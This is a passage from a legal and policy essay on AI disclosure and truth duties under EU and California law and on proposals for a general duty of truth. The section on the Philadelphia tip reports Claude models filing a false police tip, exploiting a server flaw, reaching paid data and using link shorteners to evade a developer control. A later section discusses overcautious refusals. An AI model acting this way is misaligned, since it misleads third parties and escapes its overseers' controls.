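1. **Who owes the truth?** Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use the personal data does. noyb's complaints treat OpenAI as that company. In American defamation law, the duty falls on whoever publishes the false statement, and the suits against OpenAI and Google test whether that includes an AI developer.
2. **To whom?** The person whom the statement is about can enforce the duty, even if he has never used the chatbot.
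3. **About what?** The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person. Defamation law covers only false statements of fact that harm a reputation.
4. **What counts as a breach?** Holding or producing inaccurate data can breach the GDPR if the company has not taken every reasonable step to prevent or correct it, and a disclaimer does not cure the error. An American plaintiff must prove fault, and a disclaimer may defeat the claim if it affected how a reasonable reader understood the answer.
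5. **What is the remedy?** European regulators can order correction or erasure and impose fines, and people can sue for any damage they prove. American courts mainly award damages, which may come years after the false answer and do not oblige the developer to correct its model.

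## Disclosure duties in the EU AI Act and California's AI laws

Holmen, Walters and Starbuck all relied on general laws about privacy or reputation. Legislators have also enacted honesty duties specifically for AI, though none requires answers to be true. Some require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. California also forbids developers of the most powerful models to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, and makes them report certain serious incidents.

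### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

People often cannot tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. In an experiment Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, people exchanged messages with a human and a chatbot for five minutes, then picked which one was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person.

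Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems meant for direct contact with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (current wording from the European Commission's *Article 50*). Providers must give this information clearly and no later than the first interaction. A provider is usually the developer, but a company that markets another firm's system under its own name also counts as one.

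The provider can leave out the notice if the fact would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report crimes.

Article 50 contains four further duties:

- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.
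- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, they can do this in a way that does not spoil it.
- Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not do so if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

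Under the last exception, a newspaper could publish an AI-written article about a water shortage without a label if an editor had checked it and the paper took editorial responsibility for it, so readers would still know who was accountable for mistakes.

Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 50's disclosure duties still applied from 2 August, as the law firm Cobalt points out. Providers of generative systems on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding, and that a company can sign the voluntary code of practice and still be in breach.

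The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies. Anyone can complain to the responsible national authority, but the Act does not entitle a misled user to compensation.

California's 2018 bot law is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Article 50, by contrast, requires disclosure even from companies that don't intend to deceive anyone. Under the California law, a person who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state has to use its general unfair competition statute, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per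 violation.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not one. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is not human. By default, it must also repeat the reminder at least every three hours during continuing use and suggest a break. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

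These differences would have mattered to the car owner who got an offer by text message from Quinn, the BMW dealership's chatbot. Article 50 would very likely have required a notice, because a text from someone called Quinn is not obviously from a machine. Neither Californian law would clearly have required one. Under the bot law, California would have to prove that the dealership meant to deceive him, and the law may not cover text messages at all. SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service.

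### Whether notices change what people believe or do

In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or from a chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told this were more curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

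A business that expects to lose four in five sales by disclosing its chatbot has a strong reason not to, so few would disclose without a legal duty. It is less clear that disclosure made the customers better off, because the chatbot offered them the same thing either way.

Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar effect in a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Nearly 700 people played repeatedly against a human or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to others. Bots got more cooperation than humans did when people thought the bots were human, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing a bot.

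A notice seems to have less effect when people are reading an argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels didn't significantly change that effect or how accurate people thought the message was.

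Customers in the sales calls could hang up as soon as they heard the notice, while Gallegos's participants saw the whole message. A notice may therefore help people decide whether to deal with a machine but do little to help them judge the machine's claims.

These experiments provide little evidence about SB 243's reminders because none of the participants had a long relationship with a chatbot. Most users of companion apps already know that they are talking to software. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have warned that frequent reminders could harm some isolated users by adding to their distress.

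### Developers' statements about their own models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers what developers disclose about themselves. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

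The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve model behavior listed in the law, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

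A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and may not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. This makes some of a company's promises enforceable, but also gives the company a reason to promise little.

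The law excuses a developer's statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This brings the ban closer to a duty to take care than the rule in *Derry v Peek*, where honest belief was enough.

Suppose a developer announces that outside testers could not get its new model to help with a biological weapon, but the developer has on file a report from those testers describing two ways to do it. Even if the executive who made the announcement had never seen the report and spoke in good faith, a court would still ask whether it was reasonable to make such a claim without checking. An announcement that testers had "examined the model thoroughly", without saying what they found, might be misleading even though it was true.

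A cautious lawyer might advise the company to say nothing about catastrophic risk. The law limits this silence by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers then know that something was withheld and can at least question the reason.

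#### Deadlines, penalties and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of them.

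Large developers that break these rules face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $600 million.

An analysis by the California Legislature lists how lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, made some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually cause harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules.

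Those rules protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who found the testers' report could take it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. If the company dismissed her, she would have to show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If the testers were contractors, they would have to rely on other laws for protection.

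### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases.

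The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

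The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later.

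SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the tip, because it does not fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, resulting in death or injury | Nobody interfered with the weights |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The tip did no harm on that scale |
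| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The false statement was addressed to the police, and did not make a catastrophe more likely |

SB 53 might not have covered Haiku 4.5, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models and this one may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The law encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold but does not require it.

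Some of the other conduct came slightly closer to being reportable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. The last of these evaded one of Anthropic's controls, but it would be reportable only if someone could show that the model had deceived Anthropic and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal.

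Even if the law had covered the tip, it would have changed little. Anthropic would have had 15 days from finding it, until 13 October, to report it, and it told the police and the public before then. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely reads its logs gets more time than one that reads them every day. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which also starts only when the developer knows of the incident. SB 53 does require large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents and to follow those procedures, which puts some indirect pressure on them to look for incidents.

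The report would also have gone confidentially to an office in California, which can pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies. The law does not provide for telling a city police force in Pennsylvania.

Other laws also fit the tip poorly. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing one has none, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. California's bot law does not apply because the tip involved no sale or vote. If the same thing happened in Europe, lawyers could dispute whether a model filling in a web form is a system "intended to interact directly with natural persons".

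A law aimed at such cases would have to make developers look for incidents as well as report them. It could give them a week to review the logs of any test in which a model can act on live websites. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to find the tip by 25 July. The company has gone further for now by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

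### Why officials can enforce these duties

Each of these duties concerns a fact that the duty-holder knows and an outsider can check. A company knows when users are talking to a machine, and an inspector can open a conversation and check for a notice. A developer knows what its testers reported, and the Attorney General can compare the report with the announcement. Investigators can read a company's internal messages to find out when it discovered an incident. These officials don't have to decide what is true about vaccines or the causes of poverty to enforce the duties.

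Some parts of these laws are harder to check. The bot law depends on what a person intended. If a developer calls the risk of a catastrophe low, nobody can prove the forecast wrong, though an official could check whether the developer's own assessment reached that conclusion.

Outsiders also need access to the evidence. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for 81 days without knowing what had written it, and found out only because Anthropic searched its logs and told them. SB 53's whistleblower rules are meant to help when a company is less forthcoming, but they work only if an employee knows about the problem and is willing to speak up.

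### The truth of ordinary answers

The main criticism of these laws is that a company can obey all of them while its chatbot gives people false information. Even if Air Canada had clearly labeled its chatbot as AI, Moffatt would still have read the wrong refund rule. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident excludes the blood clots that nearly killed Winters, as well as errors that cost thousands of people a few dollars each. Article 50 also leaves open the gap that Wachter and colleagues found in EU law, because none of its duties concerns whether an answer is true.

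A notice could weaken a user's legal position, because a company may cite it to argue that nobody should have relied on the answer. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's suit. A notice that says only that a chatbot is a machine should help a company less than a warning about errors. The German judges in the beauty clinic's case did not think that consumers trust an answer less because it comes from a machine.

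Legislators could reply that consumer law, negligence and data protection already deal with some false answers, and that a regulator with power over the rest would have to judge the truth of almost anything. In the United States, such a power would also face the Supreme Court's objections in *Alvarez*. These are good reasons to keep disclosure duties narrow, but they do not help a person who receives a false answer that neither those duties nor the older laws cover.

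### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** Under Article 50 it is the provider or the deployer, depending on the duty. In California it is the person who uses a bot to deceive, the operator of a companion chatbot, or the developer of a frontier model.
2. **To whom?** Notices are for the people who deal with the system or see its output. SB 53 protects the public from misleading statements, but incident reports go to a state office in confidence.
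3. **About what?** The machine-identity laws cover whether a person is dealing with AI or seeing something it made. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, the developer's handling of them, and critical safety incidents.
4. **What counts as a breach?** Leaving out a required notice is enough under Article 50 and SB 243, while the bot law requires an intent to deceive. Under SB 53, a developer is in breach if it makes a materially misleading statement without good faith and reasonable grounds, or reports an incident late.
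5. **What is the remedy?** European authorities can impose fines, and California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers under SB 53. Only SB 243 gives an injured user a claim for damages.

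## Proposals for a general duty of truth on AI developers

Suppose a student asks a chatbot about Scots, and it wrongly describes the language as English spoken with an accent. She has not bought or lost anything, and the answer does not defame anyone. No law yet gives her a claim, so the developer has little legal reason to correct the mistake.

Two groups of researchers have proposed duties that would cover such answers. Wachter and colleagues want European law to require developers to minimise what they call careless speech. A year before ChatGPT's release, Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods" and that specialised bodies should judge whether they do.

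### Careless speech and its harms

Careless speech is plausible, confident model output with subtle errors or omissions whose harm builds up over time. Wachter and colleagues call an answer careless if an average user would reasonably take it as factual and it has at least one of these faults: it contains an error, relies on a single school of thought, leaves out vital context, hides its uncertainty, cites nothing, invents sources or summarises real ones wrongly. An answer can have some of these faults without containing a false sentence, so the proposal requires some candour as well as truthfulness.

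The immediate harm is that someone forms a false belief, but the researchers worry more about the effect on shared knowledge. Models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training text, so minority accounts of history may fade. Errors can also pass from training text into models and back. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and in January 2024 ChatGPT answered a request for Scots with accented English. Other enthusiasts could now use a chatbot to write more such articles.

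This example shows how an error could spread, but not how often this happens. The researchers accept that nobody can yet give a full account of the collective harm. They rely partly on experiments in which image models deteriorated after training on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoid this deterioration if developers add synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing the human data. That makes the worst predicted outcome less likely, though a model could still repeat a particular mistake about Scots.

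### Three possible duty-holders

Wachter and colleagues consider three groups that could owe a duty: users, companies that build applications for one purpose, and developers of general-purpose models.

Users often have a duty already. An advertiser must describe a product accurately even if a model wrote the text. A single-purpose application may do work like that of a profession with its own duties, such as a hospital chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. But the law does not always extend professionals' duties to their suppliers. American judges have used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, and its maker does not have to meet the standards of openness that apply to a court.

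General-purpose models are the hardest case because no single profession resembles them. Researchers have suggested building a general duty from the duties of particular professions, since the same chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and schoolwork. This argument has a gap, because a doctor's duty depends on her relationship with the patient as well as on the subject.

### The search for truth duties in European law

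The researchers then looked for duties that Europe already recognises, mainly in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Freedom of expression is a weak basis for a general duty of truth because it protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones. Speakers may have to prove what they said if it harms someone else's reputation or other rights, but listeners have little protection against falsehoods. Wachter and colleagues cite *Schuman v. Poland* (2014), in which, according to a handbook on the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Court of Human Rights refused to recognise a right against false content. The court has also declined to arbitrate debates among historians, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

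In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), people living near a chemical factory complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the state had not told them about the factory's dangers. The court would not derive a duty to inform them from freedom of expression, but it found that Italy had violated their right to private and family life because the missing information concerned a threat to their homes.

Other fields impose duties of truth, but none of these clearly covers the developer of a general-purpose chatbot:

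| Field | Existing duty | Difficulty for a claim against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Journalists must act in good faith to provide accurate information | A developer may not count as a journalist |
| Science | A UNESCO recommendation calls for honest reporting and lets institutions dismiss researchers who fake results | It is not binding and covers only higher education |
| Education | States must ensure that teaching is "objective, critical and pluralistic" | The duty falls on states and schools |
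| Archives and libraries | National laws require accurate records | They mostly concern public institutions |
| Advertising | EU law bans misleading commercial claims | It does not extend to most of a chatbot's answers |

The researchers find the duties of archives and libraries the most promising of those connected with free expression, because people use chatbots as reference works. Archival law also serves the right to know about past abuses. But an archivist has to preserve a document faithfully even if it is full of lies. A Soviet report falsely blaming Germany for the Katyn massacre belongs in the archive as much as the Soviet order to carry it out. The comparison therefore gives more support to a duty to report sources accurately than to a duty to say only what is true.

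A court might treat AI companies as researchers because they run research laboratories. But a duty of truth on OpenAI's research staff could improve the company's published papers without changing ChatGPT's answers.

New legislation could go further. The Charter protects the freedom to run a business, but the EU can limit it in the public interest. In *Deutsches Weintor* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on describing a wine as "easily digestible". The judges thought the phrase was incomplete, even if correct, because it left out the dangers of alcohol. A law against careless speech would need a comparable justification, and damage to shared knowledge is harder to show than damage from drinking.

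The duties in the survey are therefore confined to particular sectors, professions and public bodies, and none gives the student a claim.

### The autocomplete ruling

The researchers' most promising precedent came from a German court. In May 2010, the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics noticed that Google's autocomplete added "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to his name. He said he had no connection with either. A Cologne appeal court rejected his claim in 2012, reasoning that the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages.

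In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), Germany's highest civil court, the BGH, disagreed. Google designs its suggestions to be useful, so users expect a suggested word to relate to the name, or at least think it might. The judges held that the suggestions therefore implied a real connection between the man and fraud. They also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's program had put the words together.

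The court then limited Google's responsibility. It held that Google had done nothing wrong by developing the software and did not have to check every suggestion in advance. Google was responsible in principle only once it knew of a violation, and then had to prevent similar violations.

The BGH sent the case back to Cologne without finally deciding whether Google was liable. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete "Autocomplete" Entries*, reports that the Cologne court then ordered Google to stop suggesting "Scientology" because the company had refused to remove it when the man complained. The court made no order about "Betrug" because Google had removed it quickly, and it awarded the man no compensation.

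Wachter and colleagues build on this case because language models resemble autocomplete. Companies design both to be helpful, and both produce new combinations of words from other people's text. Users may trust the output even if they know roughly how the system works. The researchers therefore think a court could hold developers responsible for careless speech too.

The researchers acknowledge two serious limits. First, Google had to act only after a complaint, whereas the researchers want developers to prevent errors beforehand. Second, the man could complain because the suggestions damaged his reputation. Nobody has a comparable personal right in the grammar of Scots, so complaining to the developer would not give the student a legal claim.

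German courts have since dealt with generated text, but only in cases where it harmed a specific person or group. According to an order of Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg, Grok wrote on X in August 2025 that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. That was false, and the court banned xAI from repeating it in a preliminary injunction of 23 September, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports. heise online's *LG Hamburg* quotes Campact's Astrid Deilmann as saying that even chatbots like Grok are "committed to the truth". The order supports only the narrower conclusion that xAI must not spread a particular falsehood about the group that sued.

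The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries had the same limit. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the judges relied on the fact that the false claims did not appear in the underlying search results and that only Google could correct the system. Both would often be true of a wrong answer about Scots, but the claimants in Munich were two publishing companies that the summaries had defamed.

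### What the proposed duty would require

Because existing law falls short, Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to developers of general-purpose models and to companies that build products on them. They would have to:

- align their models with reliable evidence, and not rely mainly on how often a statement appears in the training text;
- draw on varied and representative sources;
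- report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this;
- consult the people concerned about especially contentious topics, and involve the public in decisions about training.

These duties govern how a company builds its model. A wrong answer would be evidence that the company had built it badly, but would not automatically be a breach. Food hygiene law works in a similar way, since an inspector can require a clean kitchen without checking every meal.

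However, the proposal is much less specific than a hygiene code. It names no regulator, penalty or acceptable error rate. A developer could publish a long report and hold several consultations, and neither the developer nor a judge would know whether that was enough.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

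To apply the definition, evaluators would first estimate how accurate the statement is, using everything now known. They would then estimate how accurate it would have seemed to a benchmark group of comparable AI systems with the information available at the time. The statement would be negligent only if both estimates fell below a set threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a chatbot tells a walker that a bridge is open an hour after it has collapsed. The evaluators know about the collapse and score the statement at 0. The benchmark systems have no information about the collapse and score the statement at 0.95, so the chatbot is wrong but not negligent. If the collapse had been in the news for a week, the benchmark score might be 0.1, and the same answer would be negligent.

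The test does not depend on what the chatbot believed, because the researchers fear that a rule requiring only honesty would reward developers for training systems to believe convenient falsehoods. A company also could not excuse itself by releasing a poor model, because evaluators would compare the answer with what other systems could do, and the standard would rise as those systems improved.

A certifier or an adjudicator could apply the test. A certifier would examine a system before its release. It would need to ask many questions, since a few hundred could easily miss a falsehood that occurs in one answer in a thousand. It would also have to check that the company released the same system it had submitted. An adjudicator would judge particular answers after someone reported them, and would need a record of the conversation.

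Penalties would rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood. One formula in the proposal scores each statement's falsity as:

(1 − accuracy)^a

A higher value of *a* gives more weight to flagrant falsehoods. Twenty slightly loose statements, each with an accuracy of 0.9, add up to 2 points if *a* is 1 but only 0.02 if *a* is 3. One complete falsehood, with an accuracy of 0, scores 1 point in both cases. When *a* is 3, a developer would therefore gain far more by preventing the falsehood than by preventing the loose statements.

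The developer would be responsible if it had not built the system to be accurate, and the deployer or user would be responsible if they had instructed the system to mislead. Nobody would be at fault if the error came from a reputable outside source. The duty would almost never require a system to volunteer information, so it demands less candour than the duty to minimise careless speech.

### One question about the minimum wage

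A town councillor asks a chatbot whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. Economists disagree about this. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether they agreed that a US minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About 34% agreed and 32% disagreed.

The two proposals would treat possible answers as follows:

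| Chatbot's answer | Negligent falsehood test | Duty to minimise careless speech |
|---|---|---|
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment | Probably negligent, because it is far too confident | Careless, because it hides the disagreement and cites nothing |
| It probably costs few jobs, but many economists disagree | Acceptable | Possibly careless, because it cites nothing |
| The Chicago panel agreed that it would cost jobs | Negligent, because anyone can check the survey | Careless, because it misreports its source |
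| The panel was divided, with links to the survey and to leading studies on each side | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Evans and colleagues also use the minimum wage as an example. Their evaluators could object to the first answer just for its confidence, without deciding who is right. They could also check smaller factual claims, such as the survey result, that help the councillor make up her own mind.

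The two schemes would differ more in their procedures than in their verdicts. Under the negligent falsehood scheme, the councillor could report the first answer to an adjudicator, who might penalise the developer. Under the duty to minimise careless speech, a regulator would examine how the developer had chosen its economic sources and whether it had consulted employers, unions and researchers. This review could improve thousands of answers, but it would not give the councillor a ruling on the one she received.

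Neither proposal would compensate her if she had already voted based on a false answer, and that vote would be hard to value in money.

### Changes in European law since 2024

When Wachter and colleagues wrote their article, the EU was negotiating two directives on liability. One of them, the AI liability directive, would have helped people prove claims that depend on a company's fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal made little difference to the student, because even under the directive she would have needed to prove fault and a harm that the law recognises.

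The other directive became law. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. The directive compensates people for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless they use it only for professional purposes;
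- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes.

Compensation can include pain and suffering resulting from this damage, if national law allows it. The directive does not cover a false belief alone or purely financial loss, so a European in Moffatt's position could not use it to recover the price of a flight.

A home programmer might have a better claim. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and attackers can publish malicious code under those names. If she installed such a package on a chatbot's advice and it deleted her family photographs, the directive would cover this kind of damage, but she would still have to show that the chatbot was defective.

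A developer might reply that bad advice is not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the publisher was not liable for a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information from the meaning of "product". A claimant could argue that a chatbot's answer is something the software does, whereas a newspaper merely carries its text. Courts will have to decide whether to accept that distinction.

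The AI Act has not filled the gap either. Wachter and colleagues thought work on standards might bring misinformation under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. The code describes this as strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which does not fit an accidental mistake about Scots.

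### Who decides what is true

Critics of any general duty can point out that whoever applies it gains power over what machines tell millions of people. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously and describe how a government could appoint sympathetic evaluators, whose early rulings would influence later ones.

The researchers' main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats. A chatbot could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evaluators would also publish their reasons and revise their rulings when new evidence appeared. The researchers consider using several evaluation bodies, so that no single one decides what counts as true, but admit that this raises the chance that someone will capture at least one.

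These safeguards would work best in a country with independent courts and a free press. A government that controlled both could ignore the safeguards, and would have a ready-made institution for censorship. In the United States, free speech law would be another obstacle.

Wachter and colleagues propose regulating how developers handle evidence, so that no public or private body becomes the sole judge of truth. But someone must still decide which sources are representative and whom to consult, and those choices can settle a dispute in advance.

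While the Soviet Union still blamed Germany for the Katyn massacre, for example, a developer that merely counted published views could have presented the two accounts as equally credible. The researchers address this risk by judging a debate partly on whether people can take part without coercion and challenge each other's claims. Soviet historians could not safely challenge the official account, so it would deserve little weight. However, a regulator that used this test would be judging evidence and could not claim merely to be checking procedure.

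### Overcautious models

A duty that penalises false answers but not silence gives developers a reason to make their models answer fewer questions. Suppose a developer earns 10 cents from each correct answer and pays €10 in penalties for each false one. It will make money only by answering questions on which the model is more than 99% likely to be right. It would therefore have a reason to withhold an explanation of why a user's boiler has stopped if that explanation is only 80% likely to be right, even if the user wants it.

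Evans and colleagues expect customers to discourage developers from making their systems too cautious, because people find constant caveats irritating and will choose a system that uses fewer. They would also set the standard of truthfulness at a level that current systems can meet. Customers may be a weak check on caution about rarely asked questions, though, because a developer would lose few subscribers if its chatbot stopped answering them.

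A regulator could measure and publish both errors and unanswered questions, so that customers could see whether a company's models had become more accurate or were just answering fewer questions. The duty to minimise careless speech also discourages evasive half-answers, because missing context counts as a fault, but it sets no rule for when a model should decline to answer.

### Incidental truth tellers

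In 2024 Wachter and colleagues described language models as "incidental truth tellers". They meant that a model produces true statements because these are common in its training text and human raters tend to prefer them, not because anyone built it to establish the truth. They considered most technical remedies only partial fixes.

This description no longer fits every system. Many AI systems now write mathematical proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check each step. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, regardless of how the model found the argument. The truth of the result is not incidental, because the system is designed to reject proofs that fail.

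Few questions have answers that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. If an engineer asked an AI system to prove that a beam will hold a given load, Lean could confirm the mathematics but not the measurements of the beam. There is also no formal proof that a minimum wage reduces employment.

Systems that search the web and cite their sources are an intermediate case. A user can compare the answer with the source, and a developer can automate part of that comparison. But the source may be wrong, or the summary may depart from it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented an indictment of the former British prime minister Boris Johnson and linked to a *Financial Times* article that discussed both him and Donald Trump. The Munich case shows that Google's summaries could still add claims that were not in their sources in 2026.

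The researchers' weaker claim, that developers do not treat truth as an overriding requirement, has held up better. Chatbots differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that some developers still give truth less priority than others do.

Better technology also strengthens the case for a duty of care, because a company that does not check its citations has a weaker excuse once its competitors routinely check theirs.

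### Narrower proposals that require harm

Some lawmakers have preferred to make it easier to sue when a false answer causes a loss. A222, a bill introduced in the New York Assembly in 2025, would make businesses liable if their chatbots gave customers materially misleading information that led to financial loss or other demonstrable harm. A business would be liable even if it had told customers they were dealing with a chatbot. The bill would cover businesses that deploy chatbots, but not developers that only license the technology to them.

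California has enacted a smaller change. Under AB 316, DLA Piper explains, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The law would have defeated Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it does not make any previously lawful answer unlawful.

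These measures are easier to apply than a general duty because a judge can start from a receipt or a medical record. They would also raise fewer fears of the state deciding what is true. But if a chatbot misinforms a million students about Scots and none of them loses money, nobody can sue. This weakness led Wachter and colleagues to propose a broader duty.

### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** Both proposals would place duties on developers and on companies that deploy their models. Under the negligent falsehood scheme, a user who instructed a system to mislead could also be responsible.
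2. **To whom?** The duty to minimise careless speech would protect society as a whole. The negligent falsehood scheme would protect anyone who relied on AI statements, and people could report particular answers.
3. **About what?** Both would cover factual answers on any subject, though evaluators could set different standards for different fields.
4. **What counts as a breach?** A company would breach the duty to minimise careless speech by failing to take adequate steps in building its model. Under the other scheme, the breach would be a statement that comparable systems could have recognised as probably false.
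5. **What is the remedy?** Wachter and colleagues do not specify one beyond public reporting and participation. Evans and colleagues suggest penalties or the loss of a certificate. Neither proposal offers compensation for a false belief alone, and nor does the new Product Liability Directive.

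## Safety refusals and the duty not to deceive

A chatbot that declines to explain why a boiler has stopped mostly inconveniences its user. Developers also restrict information that could help someone injure or kill people, and few lawyers would want a duty of truth to forbid such restrictions. But some ways of withholding the information leave the user with a false belief.

### Four responses to one dangerous question

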